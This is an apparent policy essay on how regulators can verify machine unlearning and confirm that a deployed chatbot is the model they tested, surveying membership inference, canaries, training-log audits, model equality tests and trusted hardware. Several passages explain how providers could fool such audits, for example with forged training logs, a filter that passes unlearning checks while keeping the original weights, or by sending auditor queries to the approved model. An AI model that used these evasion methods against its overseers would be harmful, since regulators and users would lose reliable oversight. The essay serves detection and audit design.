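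OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, but welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work. The agreement gives Apollo Research the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, including whether a restriction weakened its conclusions, which should help outsiders judge for themselves.

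Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. The projects at OpenAI also concern dangerous behaviour by models, so they are unlikely to show whether the company handles erasure requests or copyright lawfully.

Data protection authorities can investigate those matters without an invitation, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand information and enter a company's premises. But they need staff who can make use of what they find. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's work at Anthropic, that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

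## Can an outsider confirm that information has been removed?

An inspector with access to the tenancy company's office still has to know what to look for. Suppose the company tells Ms Adler that it has removed the story of her eviction from its model. The inspector asks the chatbot about her in twenty different ways, and no answer mentions an eviction. This is only weak evidence of removal, because refusal training or a filter would give the same result. The model's weights could also still contain the story, but with a probability too low for it to appear in the answers.

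Xu and colleagues point out that exact unlearning requires much more than matching a retrained reference model on a finite set of prompts. They also treat a missing test as a gap in the evidence, not a pass. If nobody has checked the company's chat logs, its claim to have removed the story is unsupported, however well the model performs.

The right check would be to compare the model with one retrained without the information, but almost nobody has such a model. Gulati and Wunder note in *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) that a company that can afford to retrain for a particular request can just deploy the retrained model. An outsider would need the company's data and code, as well as the money, to retrain it. Inspectors therefore have to rely on less direct evidence.

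### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, so the simplest version flags any text whose probability exceeds a threshold. This requires token probabilities, which a chatbot's users don't normally get.

Stronger versions train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the model in question resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to see how well this works. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. On models trained in the usual way,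 the test never reached 0.7, and on the largest it scored 0.553. Repetition made detection easier, raising the score from 0.620 to 0.744 when one small model processed half as many texts twice each. The test used 128 reference models, so an inspector with enough computing power to run it could also produce a retrained reference.

Tests for particular details do even worse. *EL-MIA* (2025) tested small models for sensitive entities within texts. When the methods were set to wrongly flag 5% of the entities outside the training data, they caught only about 5% to 8% of those inside it, compared with 5% for random flagging. Diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, can reveal more. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that found 15% to 40% of training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. But most chatbots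 generate text differently, one token after another.

Even with a 40% detection rate, most of an inspector's flags can be wrong when the records sought are rare. If one record in 101 is of the kind the inspector wants, testing all 101 would produce on average 0.4 correct flags and one false flag, so only about 29% of the flags would be correct. At the best rates in *EL-MIA*, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

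Nobody outside the company can establish the test's false alarm rate for a commercial model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain that measuring this rate requires knowing how the model would behave if it had not trained on the text, which again requires a copy of the model retrained without it. Some researchers instead use texts written after training ended. But a news report from 2026 mentions different people and events from one written in 2016, so the test may only be detecting the date. An unpublished draft of the same article is a closer match, but the published version may have prompted other sites to cover the case, and the model could have learned from them.

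Zhang, Das and colleagues accept word-for-word extraction of a long passage as proof, so an outsider can sometimes prove that a text is in a model. There is no equally strong test for proving that a text is absent.

### Mistaking a low score for forgetting

A membership test can miss a text that the model still retains, making the removal look successful. *SMI* (2026) calls this "illusory forgetting". Gulati and Wunder found that a test can also make a successful removal look like a failure. They fine-tuned two small language models on sets of 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. A sound membership test should have scored about 0.5 on the omitted records, but the average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.474 across four combinations of model and benchmark.

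The combination examined further scored 0.257, apparently because the comparison texts came from a different population than the removed records. With texts from the same population, the score rose to 0.523. An inspector using the original comparison texts would have rejected a removal that had worked perfectly.

Gulati and Wunder then used a combination in which the test had worked to judge gradient ascent and NPO, each paired with training on retained data, as well as SCRUB. To pass, a method had to bring the membership score to between 0.45 and 0.55 and shift the model's predictions on the removed records at least half as far as retraining did, while barely changing its predictions on other records or its general performance. None of the versions they tried passed, although some badly damaged models would have passed on the membership score alone.

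### What a single model can show

The formal definition of approximate unlearning limits what any test can find. Let *S* be the set of models that a test flags as still influenced by the forget set. If a provider promises ε = 1 and δ = 0, then

Pr[unlearned model ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>1</sup> · Pr[retrained model ∈ *S*].

If the test wrongly flags 5% of retrained models, it can flag at most *e* × 5% ≈ 13.6% of unlearned ones.

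The promise is about how often a result occurs over many runs of training and removal, but a regulator usually sees one model from one run. If the test flags that model, the company can reply that up to 13.6% of properly unlearned models would also be flagged. If the test doesn't flag it, the test may be weak. A test that detects remaining influence only 8% of the time would clear a model 92% of the time even if nothing had been removed from it. The regulator would learn more if the company repeated the whole procedure. If the promise were true, the chance of the test flagging all of three independent runs would be at most 0.25%, so the regulator could reasonably reject the promise if that happened.

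Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned this idea into an audit. In each run, they added a random half of some candidate data to the training set, trained a model, and used the removal method to unlearn that half. They then tried to identify that half from the resulting model. The more often they guessed correctly, the higher ε must be. The table shows the lowest values of ε consistent with their results, for an image classifier and a small model trained on Shakespeare.

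| Removal method | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on retained data only | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on retained data | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Correction using the curvature of the error | 142.5 | 4.2 |

An ε of 79.5 allows one probability to be more than 10<sup>34</sup> times the other, so it gives no meaningful guarantee. The third method has a proof, but it applies only to simpler models than these. Two methods whose proofs covered the models they were tested on had much smaller bounds.

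However, a low bound doesn't confirm that a removal worked, so the audit can only expose false promises. For one of those two methods, the audit gave a bound of about zero even when the promised ε was 100,000, which is also no guarantee. The audit also needed 50 runs for calibration and 10 for evaluation to test each method in the table. At €2 million a run, testing one method would cost the tenancy company €120 million.

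### Strings planted before training

A canary, or planted test string, can solve the problem of the unknown false alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model later, an auditor compares the probability it assigns to the real number with the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives. If the model never trained on the number, every position in the ranking is equally likely. With *N* possible numbers, the chance that the real one ranks among the top *k* is therefore at most

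*k* / *N*.

With a billion possible numbers, a number would rank in the top 1,000 by chance at most once in a million times. The auditor needs token probabilities but no retrained model. They can estimate the ranking from a sample of the alternatives.

This guarantee covers only false accusations, so the test can still miss data that a model retains. A model may never have memorised the number, so an ordinary ranking after a removal is weak evidence unless the number ranked near the top beforehand. Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which such tests struggled to detect memorised data and gave results that depended on the design of the canary and the prompt. A dishonest provider could also remove the number and leave the article. Someone has to plant the number before training, so it is too late for Ms Adler to use this test.

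In a related test, data owners plant mislabelled examples, ask the provider to remove them, and check whether the model still gives the wrong labels. The *SMI* paper objects that ordinary defences against such manipulation can stop the model from giving those labels without any unlearning.

### Comparing the model before and after

A provider that keeps the original model can show what changed. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure how much the removal lowered the log-probability of each token in an answer, on average:

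*G* = average of [log π<sub>0</sub>(token) − log π<sub>u</sub>(token)],

where π<sub>0</sub> is the original model and π<sub>u</sub> the changed one. If *G* is large for the removed texts and near zero for the others, the provider has evidence that it treated the requested data differently. On a TOFU task, eight of eleven removal methods left a clear enough gap, while three did not, including plain gradient ascent.

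Tiwary and colleagues show that a provider can create this evidence deliberately by training the model until *G* reaches 6 for the removed texts, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average. A large gap therefore shows that the provider suppressed those texts, but not that the model matches a retrained reference.

Their complete system is even further from removal in the strict sense. It drafts answers with the original model and rejects any draft that the audit would flag. It scores well on forgetting and on the audit, but the model that writes the answers has the same weights as before the request. An inspector who relied on this audit would be certifying a filter, and would also have to trust the company's word that the "before" model was the real one.

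### Looking inside the model

Someone with access to the weights can also examine a model's internal representations of a text. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, by Yoon and colleagues, cites research that recovered supposedly forgotten information by manipulating or inspecting these representations. Finding the Adler story this way after a removal would be good evidence against the company.

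Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because the inspector may have looked in the wrong layer or used the wrong technique. A positive finding can also mislead, because inspectors often train a small program to read facts from the model's internal representations, and that program may learn the answer from its own training examples.

More access doesn't guarantee a better test. Gulati and Wunder compared tests that used only the final model's outputs with tests that used both versions of the model or the internal gradients, and found that the tests' ranking varied by setting. Researchers understand the error rates of membership tests much better than those of internal inspections, so a regulator should treat an internal inspection as a source of leads.

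### Auditing the procedure instead

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model cannot prove it has unlearned something. At each step of training, the software takes a batch of documents, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average. Two different batches can have almost the same average, so the same weights can arise with or without a particular document. For example, if two websites carried identical copies of the report about Ms Adler, the company could swap one for the other without changing the weights.

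Large batches make such swaps easier. If the documents' individual effects have variance σ², the average over *b* documents has variance σ²/*b*. The chance that it falls further than a distance *t* from the overall mean is then at most

σ² / (*b* · *t*²).

With σ² = 1 and *t* = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 documents and 1% for batches of 10,000. Most large batches therefore move the weights in nearly the same way.

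This undermines an obvious form of proof, a log of the weights before each training step and the batch used. An inspector can recompute a step and check that the result is close to the next logged weights. But a dishonest company could replace each batch in its original log that contained the article with a similar one that didn't, then present the altered log as the record of a new training run. Thudi and colleagues did this for individual steps in training a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, their substitutes reproduced the logged weights to within about 10<sup>-6</sup>. They concluded that a company can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it used.

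Thudi and colleagues' argument is strongest against a company that offers its final weights as proof. It is weaker against a definition that compares the probabilities of whole training outcomes, provided the company draws its batches at random. They reply that a company could choose its batches so that even the probabilities matched. But that would be a different training procedure, which is why they want auditors to check the procedure.

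The argument also matters less for erasure than for a dispute over whether a company used certain data. If the chatbot can still recite the Adler article, showing that another batch could have led to the same weights doesn't help the company, because the European Data Protection Board's test is whether people can recover her data.

### Can an inspector spot a forged log?

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that existing forgeries are usually easy to detect. Even an honest step produces small errors when recomputed, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than these in two number formats and about 100 times larger in a third, bfloat16.

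A forgery would be harder to detect in Ms Adler's case, because the company would have to replace only one document in a batch. In tests with batches of 100 in bfloat16, a number format developers often use for language models, the errors from replacing one document were sometimes no larger than the noise. The forger's success varied during training, and the networks had fewer than 6 million weights, so it is uncertain how well forgery would work on a large language model.

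The inspector also has to decide how much error to accept. Suliman and colleagues describe an inspector who allows an error of 10<sup>-8</sup>, the normal level on one graphics chip. A genuine log from another chip could show an error of 10<sup>-6</sup> and fail. They also report that Baluta and colleagues propose accepting no error, since the same software, hardware and random seeds should give identical results. This works if the company still has the original hardware and used settings that make the calculations repeatable.

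Spot checks would probably miss the forgery. If 5 of 100,000 steps used the article and the inspector recomputed 1,000 at random, the chance of checking any of the five would be about 5%. The company should therefore deposit a digital fingerprint of its log with a third party before anyone asks for a deletion. The inspector could then identify the steps that originally used the article and check those.

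Even a perfectly accurate log doesn't prove that the information has been removed. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a dishonest provider that retrains without the removed data but chooses batches that imitate its effect. Because the log is accurate, the provider passes even an inspection that allows no error. A company would be unlikely to pay for a full retraining just to keep one tenant's story, but it might do so to keep the benefit of valuable data, such as another firm's mathematics solutions. Letting a regulator set the random order of the training documents would make this deception much harder.

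Cryptography can reduce how much an outsider has to trust the company. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe systems that run the removal on secure hardware or produce a mathematical proof that each step was correct. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known kinds of forgery. But such a proof covers only the data and calculations the company submits, so it can't show that the company found every copy of the article or cleared its chat logs. Thudi and colleagues expect verified training to be too expensive for ordinary users to check, and suggest that a trusted regulator could do it for them.

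### What checking can expose

Grasshoff and colleagues note that attackers may be able to reconstruct removed data by comparing two versions of a model, whether the removal method is exact or approximate. Even perfect retraining doesn't prevent this, because the difference between the old and new models still contains information about the missing data. The risk is greatest for models with published weights, since anyone may have kept the old version. Users of a hosted chatbot can't normally query both versions, but they may have saved earlier answers.

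Sometimes the new version of the model alone is enough. If it responds strangely to questions about Ms Adler, that suggests someone asked the company to remove her information. On the TOFU task, Tiwary and colleagues found that only four of the eleven methods resisted this kind of detection well. A landlord could test for removal without technical skill by asking the model about her, an invented person and another tenant.

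The company also has to keep the old model, which still contains the story, as evidence to compare versions, and it has to keep the article so that an inspector can recompute the steps that used it. Keeping this evidence can delay the deletion, and the stored copies could leak. A regulator could limit these problems by taking sealed copies for a fixed period and having the company delete its own.

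A search for one person's data can also reveal other people's. The inspector should therefore work on the company's premises, start with only the text Ms Adler supplied, and report the result without including the model's output. If the inspector still needs to ask a few broader questions, a filter could hide other people's names.

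## Can a regulator confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested?

If a regulator tests the tenancy chatbot in March and is satisfied with its answers, that result applies only to the model, instructions, filters and document store the company was using then. The company may have changed any of these by June, and tenants could not tell from their screens.

### How the system in use can differ

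Since the test, the company might have fine-tuned the model without announcing it, which is called a silent update. It might have rounded the weights to save money, or started sending simple questions to a smaller model. It might have deleted an instruction, loosened a filter or launched a separate version for Austria. If the company rents its computers, the hosting firm could make some of these changes without telling it.

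Model substitution means serving a different model from the one advertised or tested. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that large models are expensive to run, so a host can save money by charging for a model with 405 billion weights but answering with one that has 70 billion. The host may also switch models because the right one is overloaded. It can also run the right model but let it reason less than the customer paid for, a problem that *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses.

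Most of these changes are legitimate if the provider discloses them and stays within the terms of its assessment. The provider is being deceptive if it knowingly lets users or the regulator believe that nothing has changed. Motive affects the penalty, but an unrecorded change makes the March result equally unreliable whether or not the provider meant to deceive anyone.

### Comparing two sets of answers

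Asking a model for its name is a poor check. Cai and colleagues gave three models from other developers a hidden instruction to identify themselves as Meta's Llama, and they generally did. Comparing answers word for word also fails, because the same model gives slightly different answers on different hardware.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers at once. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

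distance = *S*<sub>copy</sub> + *S*<sub>service</sub> − 2*S*<sub>between</sub>,

where the first two terms are the average similarity within each set of answers, and *S*<sub>between</sub> is the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To decide whether it is too large, the program can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and check how often chance produces a distance as large as the real one.

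With a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had compressed or given a hidden watermark. They then tested 31 services from nine companies, with each service offering one of four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect the output. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, which passed every test.

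Earlier answers from the same service can also serve as the trusted copy. A regulator who saved answers in March could test for an unannounced update in June without having the weights. The test even detected fine-tuning on computer code by its effect on encyclopaedia text.

This kind of test is much weaker against a provider that mixes models. When a compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, Cai and colleagues found that the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. On smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed version. A provider that recognises the auditor's questions can also send only those questions to the model that was tested.

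Someone with a copy of the weights can use *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each of the service's answers against many from the copy. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests check only whether the answers are statistically consistent with a model, not whether the service performed a particular calculation.

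### Obscure facts as a fingerprint

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. Most models can give the boiling point of water, and none can answer a sufficiently obscure question consistently. Between these extremes are questions that one model keeps answering the same way, right or wrong, while others answer differently. One of the paper's examples is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126°C.

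The auditor first has the genuine model propose such questions and keeps those it answers consistently. The auditor then asks them again to measure how often the model contradicts itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on 1.3% of 224 questions. That figure could be low by chance, so KBF assumes a true rate of up to about 4.4%. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the suspect service. About ten mismatches would be normal at the assumed rate. If there are 16 or more, the auditor rejects the service's claim.

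In tests with 16 models, KBF caught all 155 swaps of one model for another that was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 44 tests of genuine models, but with so few tests the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. If a reseller diverts only some requests, KBF can catch it 95% of the time with two rounds of questions, provided the diverted share is at least 15% to 55%, depending on the models. In a field test, KBF flagged 7 of 28 services on six resale platforms, and six of the seven claimed to offer Claude models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a similar test that also estimates the share of requests a reseller sends elsewhere.

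KBF was designed to catch dishonest resellers, and a regulator has different needs. It flagged none of nine compressed versions, and it is designed to ignore changes to instructions, temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and retrieved documents. Fang and colleagues report that Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials with such changes, and they count these alarms as errors. But a regulator may need to know that an instruction was deleted. KBF also missed 13 of 85 replacements by a more expensive model. Resellers have little reason to make that swap, but a provider might replace an assessed model with a stronger, unassessed one.

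The reseller test assumes that the official service is genuine. To check the provider itself, a regulator would have to prepare the questions on the day of the assessment. All 16 models still matched their original answers after seven weeks. Fang and colleagues retested eleven of them after 179 days, and ten still matched, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. This means that something had changed, but the test can't show what it was.

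### A hidden signal in reasoning summaries

Some hosted models display a short summary of their reasoning with each answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) presents SUMMARK, which uses these summaries to identify the model. Before release, the auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of the possible tokens, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use its listed tokens more often, but only in summaries. Later, the auditor checks whether a summary contains enough tokens from the list assigned to the model that the provider claims to be running.

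With a 1% false alarm rate, SUMMARK caught between 87% and 100% of substitutions among four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The detection rate fell to an average of 79% when someone translated the summaries into another language and back. In the worst case, a different model trained to imitate marked summaries fooled the auditor 63% of the time. SUMMARK treats a compressed version of a model as the same model, and its ability to detect the compression varied widely.

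The provider has to cooperate by running the add-on, but the auditor then needs only the claimed model name and the summary. The larger weakness is that a provider could write the summary with the right model and the answer with a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SUMMARK verifies the summary, not the answer the user relies on.

### What 300 requests can show

Suppose a provider sends 1% of its requests to another model, and an auditor can check individual requests without error. If the auditor checks 300 requests at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

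1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%.

The sample size needed depends on the share of requests diverted, not on how many the provider handles, so 300 requests are enough even for a service with a billion users. But if the check recognises only one substituted answer in ten, the chance of detecting any substitution falls to 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 26%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 requests to raise it to 95% again.

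False alarms make small diversions even harder to detect. At SUMMARK's 1% false-alarm rate, 300 summaries from an honest provider would produce about three flags, while a provider diverting 1% of requests would produce about six. An honest provider would get six or more flags about 8% of the time, so an auditor couldn't safely accuse a provider based on six flags. This calculation doesn't apply to Model Equality Testing or KBF, which evaluate a set of answers as a whole and would almost certainly miss a 1% diversion.

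If the provider uses a different model only at night, or only for users who don't pay, a regulator who sends 300 requests from a paid account during office hours won't detect the substitution.

### Proving a small share of answers

A provider could attach a mathematical proof to every answer, but this is far too slow for large models. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires proof for only a few requests, chosen by an auditor who poses as an ordinary user.

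The provider first publishes a digest of its model, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any weight does. As the model writes each answer, the provider logs the scores behind its choice of tokens and sends the user a digest of that log. The auditor then reveals who they are and demands a proof. By then, the provider can't alter the log without the change being detectable. The provider has to recompute the answer with the published model at full precision, using the same tokens, and prove how far the logged scores are from the recomputed ones.

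Ordinary rounding errors produce small differences. For Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 0.017% of tokens in normal use. That share rose to 1.7% when the researchers compressed the model to 8 bits and to 11% when they replaced it with the 8B version.

A single answer often isn't enough to detect compression. The method flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from compressed models, and between 42% and 99% of those from substitute models. Guo and colleagues put the false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 answers, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests. They propose checking 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the provider if at least four are flagged. Even if the method recognised just 1% of the bad answers, a provider that cheated on 10% of requests would fail on at least 30% of days and have less than a 3% chance of lasting ten days. If it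 cheated on only 1% of requests, its daily chance of failing would be negligible.

The method is therefore suited to detecting large-scale cheating for profit, and it works only if the provider can't recognise the auditor. Guo and colleagues present it as an alternative to trusted hardware, but their prototype runs its proofs on a protected processor, so it still relies on the chip's maker. The regulator also has to confirm that the published digest belongs to the model it tested, and would need separate digests for the instructions and filters.

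### Hardware that identifies the weights

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how this environment could be used to identify a secret model. The chip calculates a digest of the server software as it loads. That software, which is public so that anyone can inspect it, calculates a digest of the model's weights. The chip signs both digests with a key built into the hardware, and the regulator checks the signature and compares the digests with those from the test.

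*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts the test itself inside the sealed area. The provider supplies the encrypted model and the auditor supplies the encrypted questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The chip signs a statement that links the model's digest to its score, and the statement goes into a public log. Each later answer can carry a signature that links it to the same model and score. This would also catch an honest mistake, such as an engineer installing the wrong version.

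Their prototype could only run a compressed model, so they added a signed statement that one set of weights is a compressed version of another. A provider could then test the compressed version and serve the full one. The signature proves where the compressed weights came from, but not that both versions behave alike. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general exam, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The difference can be much larger for a removal request, because compressing some models to 4 bits has brought back most of the text they were meant to forget.

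The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Newer graphics processors have their own sealed areas, and Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown of only about 3% on one of these with 64 simultaneous requests. Adoption is now a bigger obstacle than running cost, because providers that use other kinds of chip might have to redesign their systems. In April 2026, *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) still described such protection for frontier models as probably coming soon.

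The guarantee depends on the security of the hardware. Imamura cites an attack that extracted the signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a provider with its own data centre has, so he recommends that a neutral party host the tests. A provider could also run many tests and publish only the ones it passed, so the regulator should specify the test in advance. A signature covers only the files that the chip measured, so a filter on another server, or a software library loaded later, can change without affecting the digest of the weights.

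| Method | Access needed | Changes caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the service and from a trusted copy or earlier date | Median of 77% in simulations | 5% in simulations; 1% in the test of companies | Under $1 per audit |
| KBF | Answers from the service and from the genuine model | All 155 full substitutions; partial ones above 15–55% of requests | None in 44 tests | Up to $0.67 per audit, plus about $7 to prepare questions for six models |
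| SUMMARK | Provider's help before release; then only summaries | 87–100% of substitutions | 1% | Training one add-on per model |
| IMMACULATE | Provider's logs, and proofs on request | Per answer: 1.3–10.3% for compression, 42–99% for substitution | Estimated below 0.001% per answer | Under 1% of speed; each proof takes 400–900 times as long as the answer |
| Trusted hardware | Signed reports from the provider's chips | Any change to a measured file, if the hardware is secure | Almost none, but harmless updates also change the digest | 3–15% lower speed on one graphics processor |

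### The right model can still break the law

Proving which model ran does not show that its behaviour is lawful. If the tenancy company proved in January 2025 that its chatbot was exactly the one a regulator had approved in November 2024, it would also be proving that the chatbot had not been updated for the amendment on emailed objections.

Imamura points out that, for software in general, a digest identifies a program but doesn't guarantee anything about what it does. If a regulator confirms that the model is the one that was tested, the earlier test result still applies, along with any gaps in that test. A mismatch doesn't prove a violation, since the replacement may comply just as well as the original. The regulator has to test the replacement's behaviour to find out.

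### When a change needs a new assessment

Under the AI Act, it already matters whether the design of an older high-risk system has changed significantly, but the technical size of a change doesn't reliably indicate its legal importance. Deleting one sentence from the chatbot's instructions changes none of its weights but could make it start giving out tenants' names, while moving the same files to new computers may matter very little. Statistical distance isn't a good threshold either, because Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on programming tasks.

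A better question would be whether a change could affect something the assessment relied on. A correction to the chat window's layout only needs to be recorded. After compression, fine-tuning, new routing rules, or changes to instructions or filters, the provider should repeat the relevant tests before release, along with a small general set to catch side effects. A new base model, a new use such as choosing between applicants for a flat, or a serious failure in the repeated tests should require a full assessment. So should a series of small updates that together take the system far from the version the regulator approved. Detecting this requires comparing each new version with the approved one as well as with its predecessor.

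A new law makes new tests necessary even if the provider has changed nothing. An urgent fix shouldn't have to wait for a full assessment, but the provider should record it at once and test it soon afterwards.

### Version records and repeated checks

For each version, the provider should record the digest and precision of the weights, the instructions, the filters, the state of the document store, the routing rules, the countries served, the test results, and the dates of use. It should send digests of these records to the regulator or a public log as it makes them, so it can't rewrite them after a complaint. The instructions themselves can stay confidential. If each answer also carries a version number, a tenant who received bad advice on 20 February can show which system produced it.

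The provider writes these records, so the regulator still has to check them against the service. Frequent small checks are better than a single large one. If a provider uses a cheaper model on one day in every 30, a regulator that tests on one random day a month has about a 33% chance of choosing such a day within a year, however many questions it asks. The regulator should also use ordinary accounts in different countries and keep changing the questions.

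A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest provider two or three times a year. The first flag should therefore lead to a second test with new questions and a request for the version records. If the records show an approved update on the date of the first flag, the regulator can test the new version. If they show no change and the second test also flags the model, the regulator has good reason to demand access to the servers.
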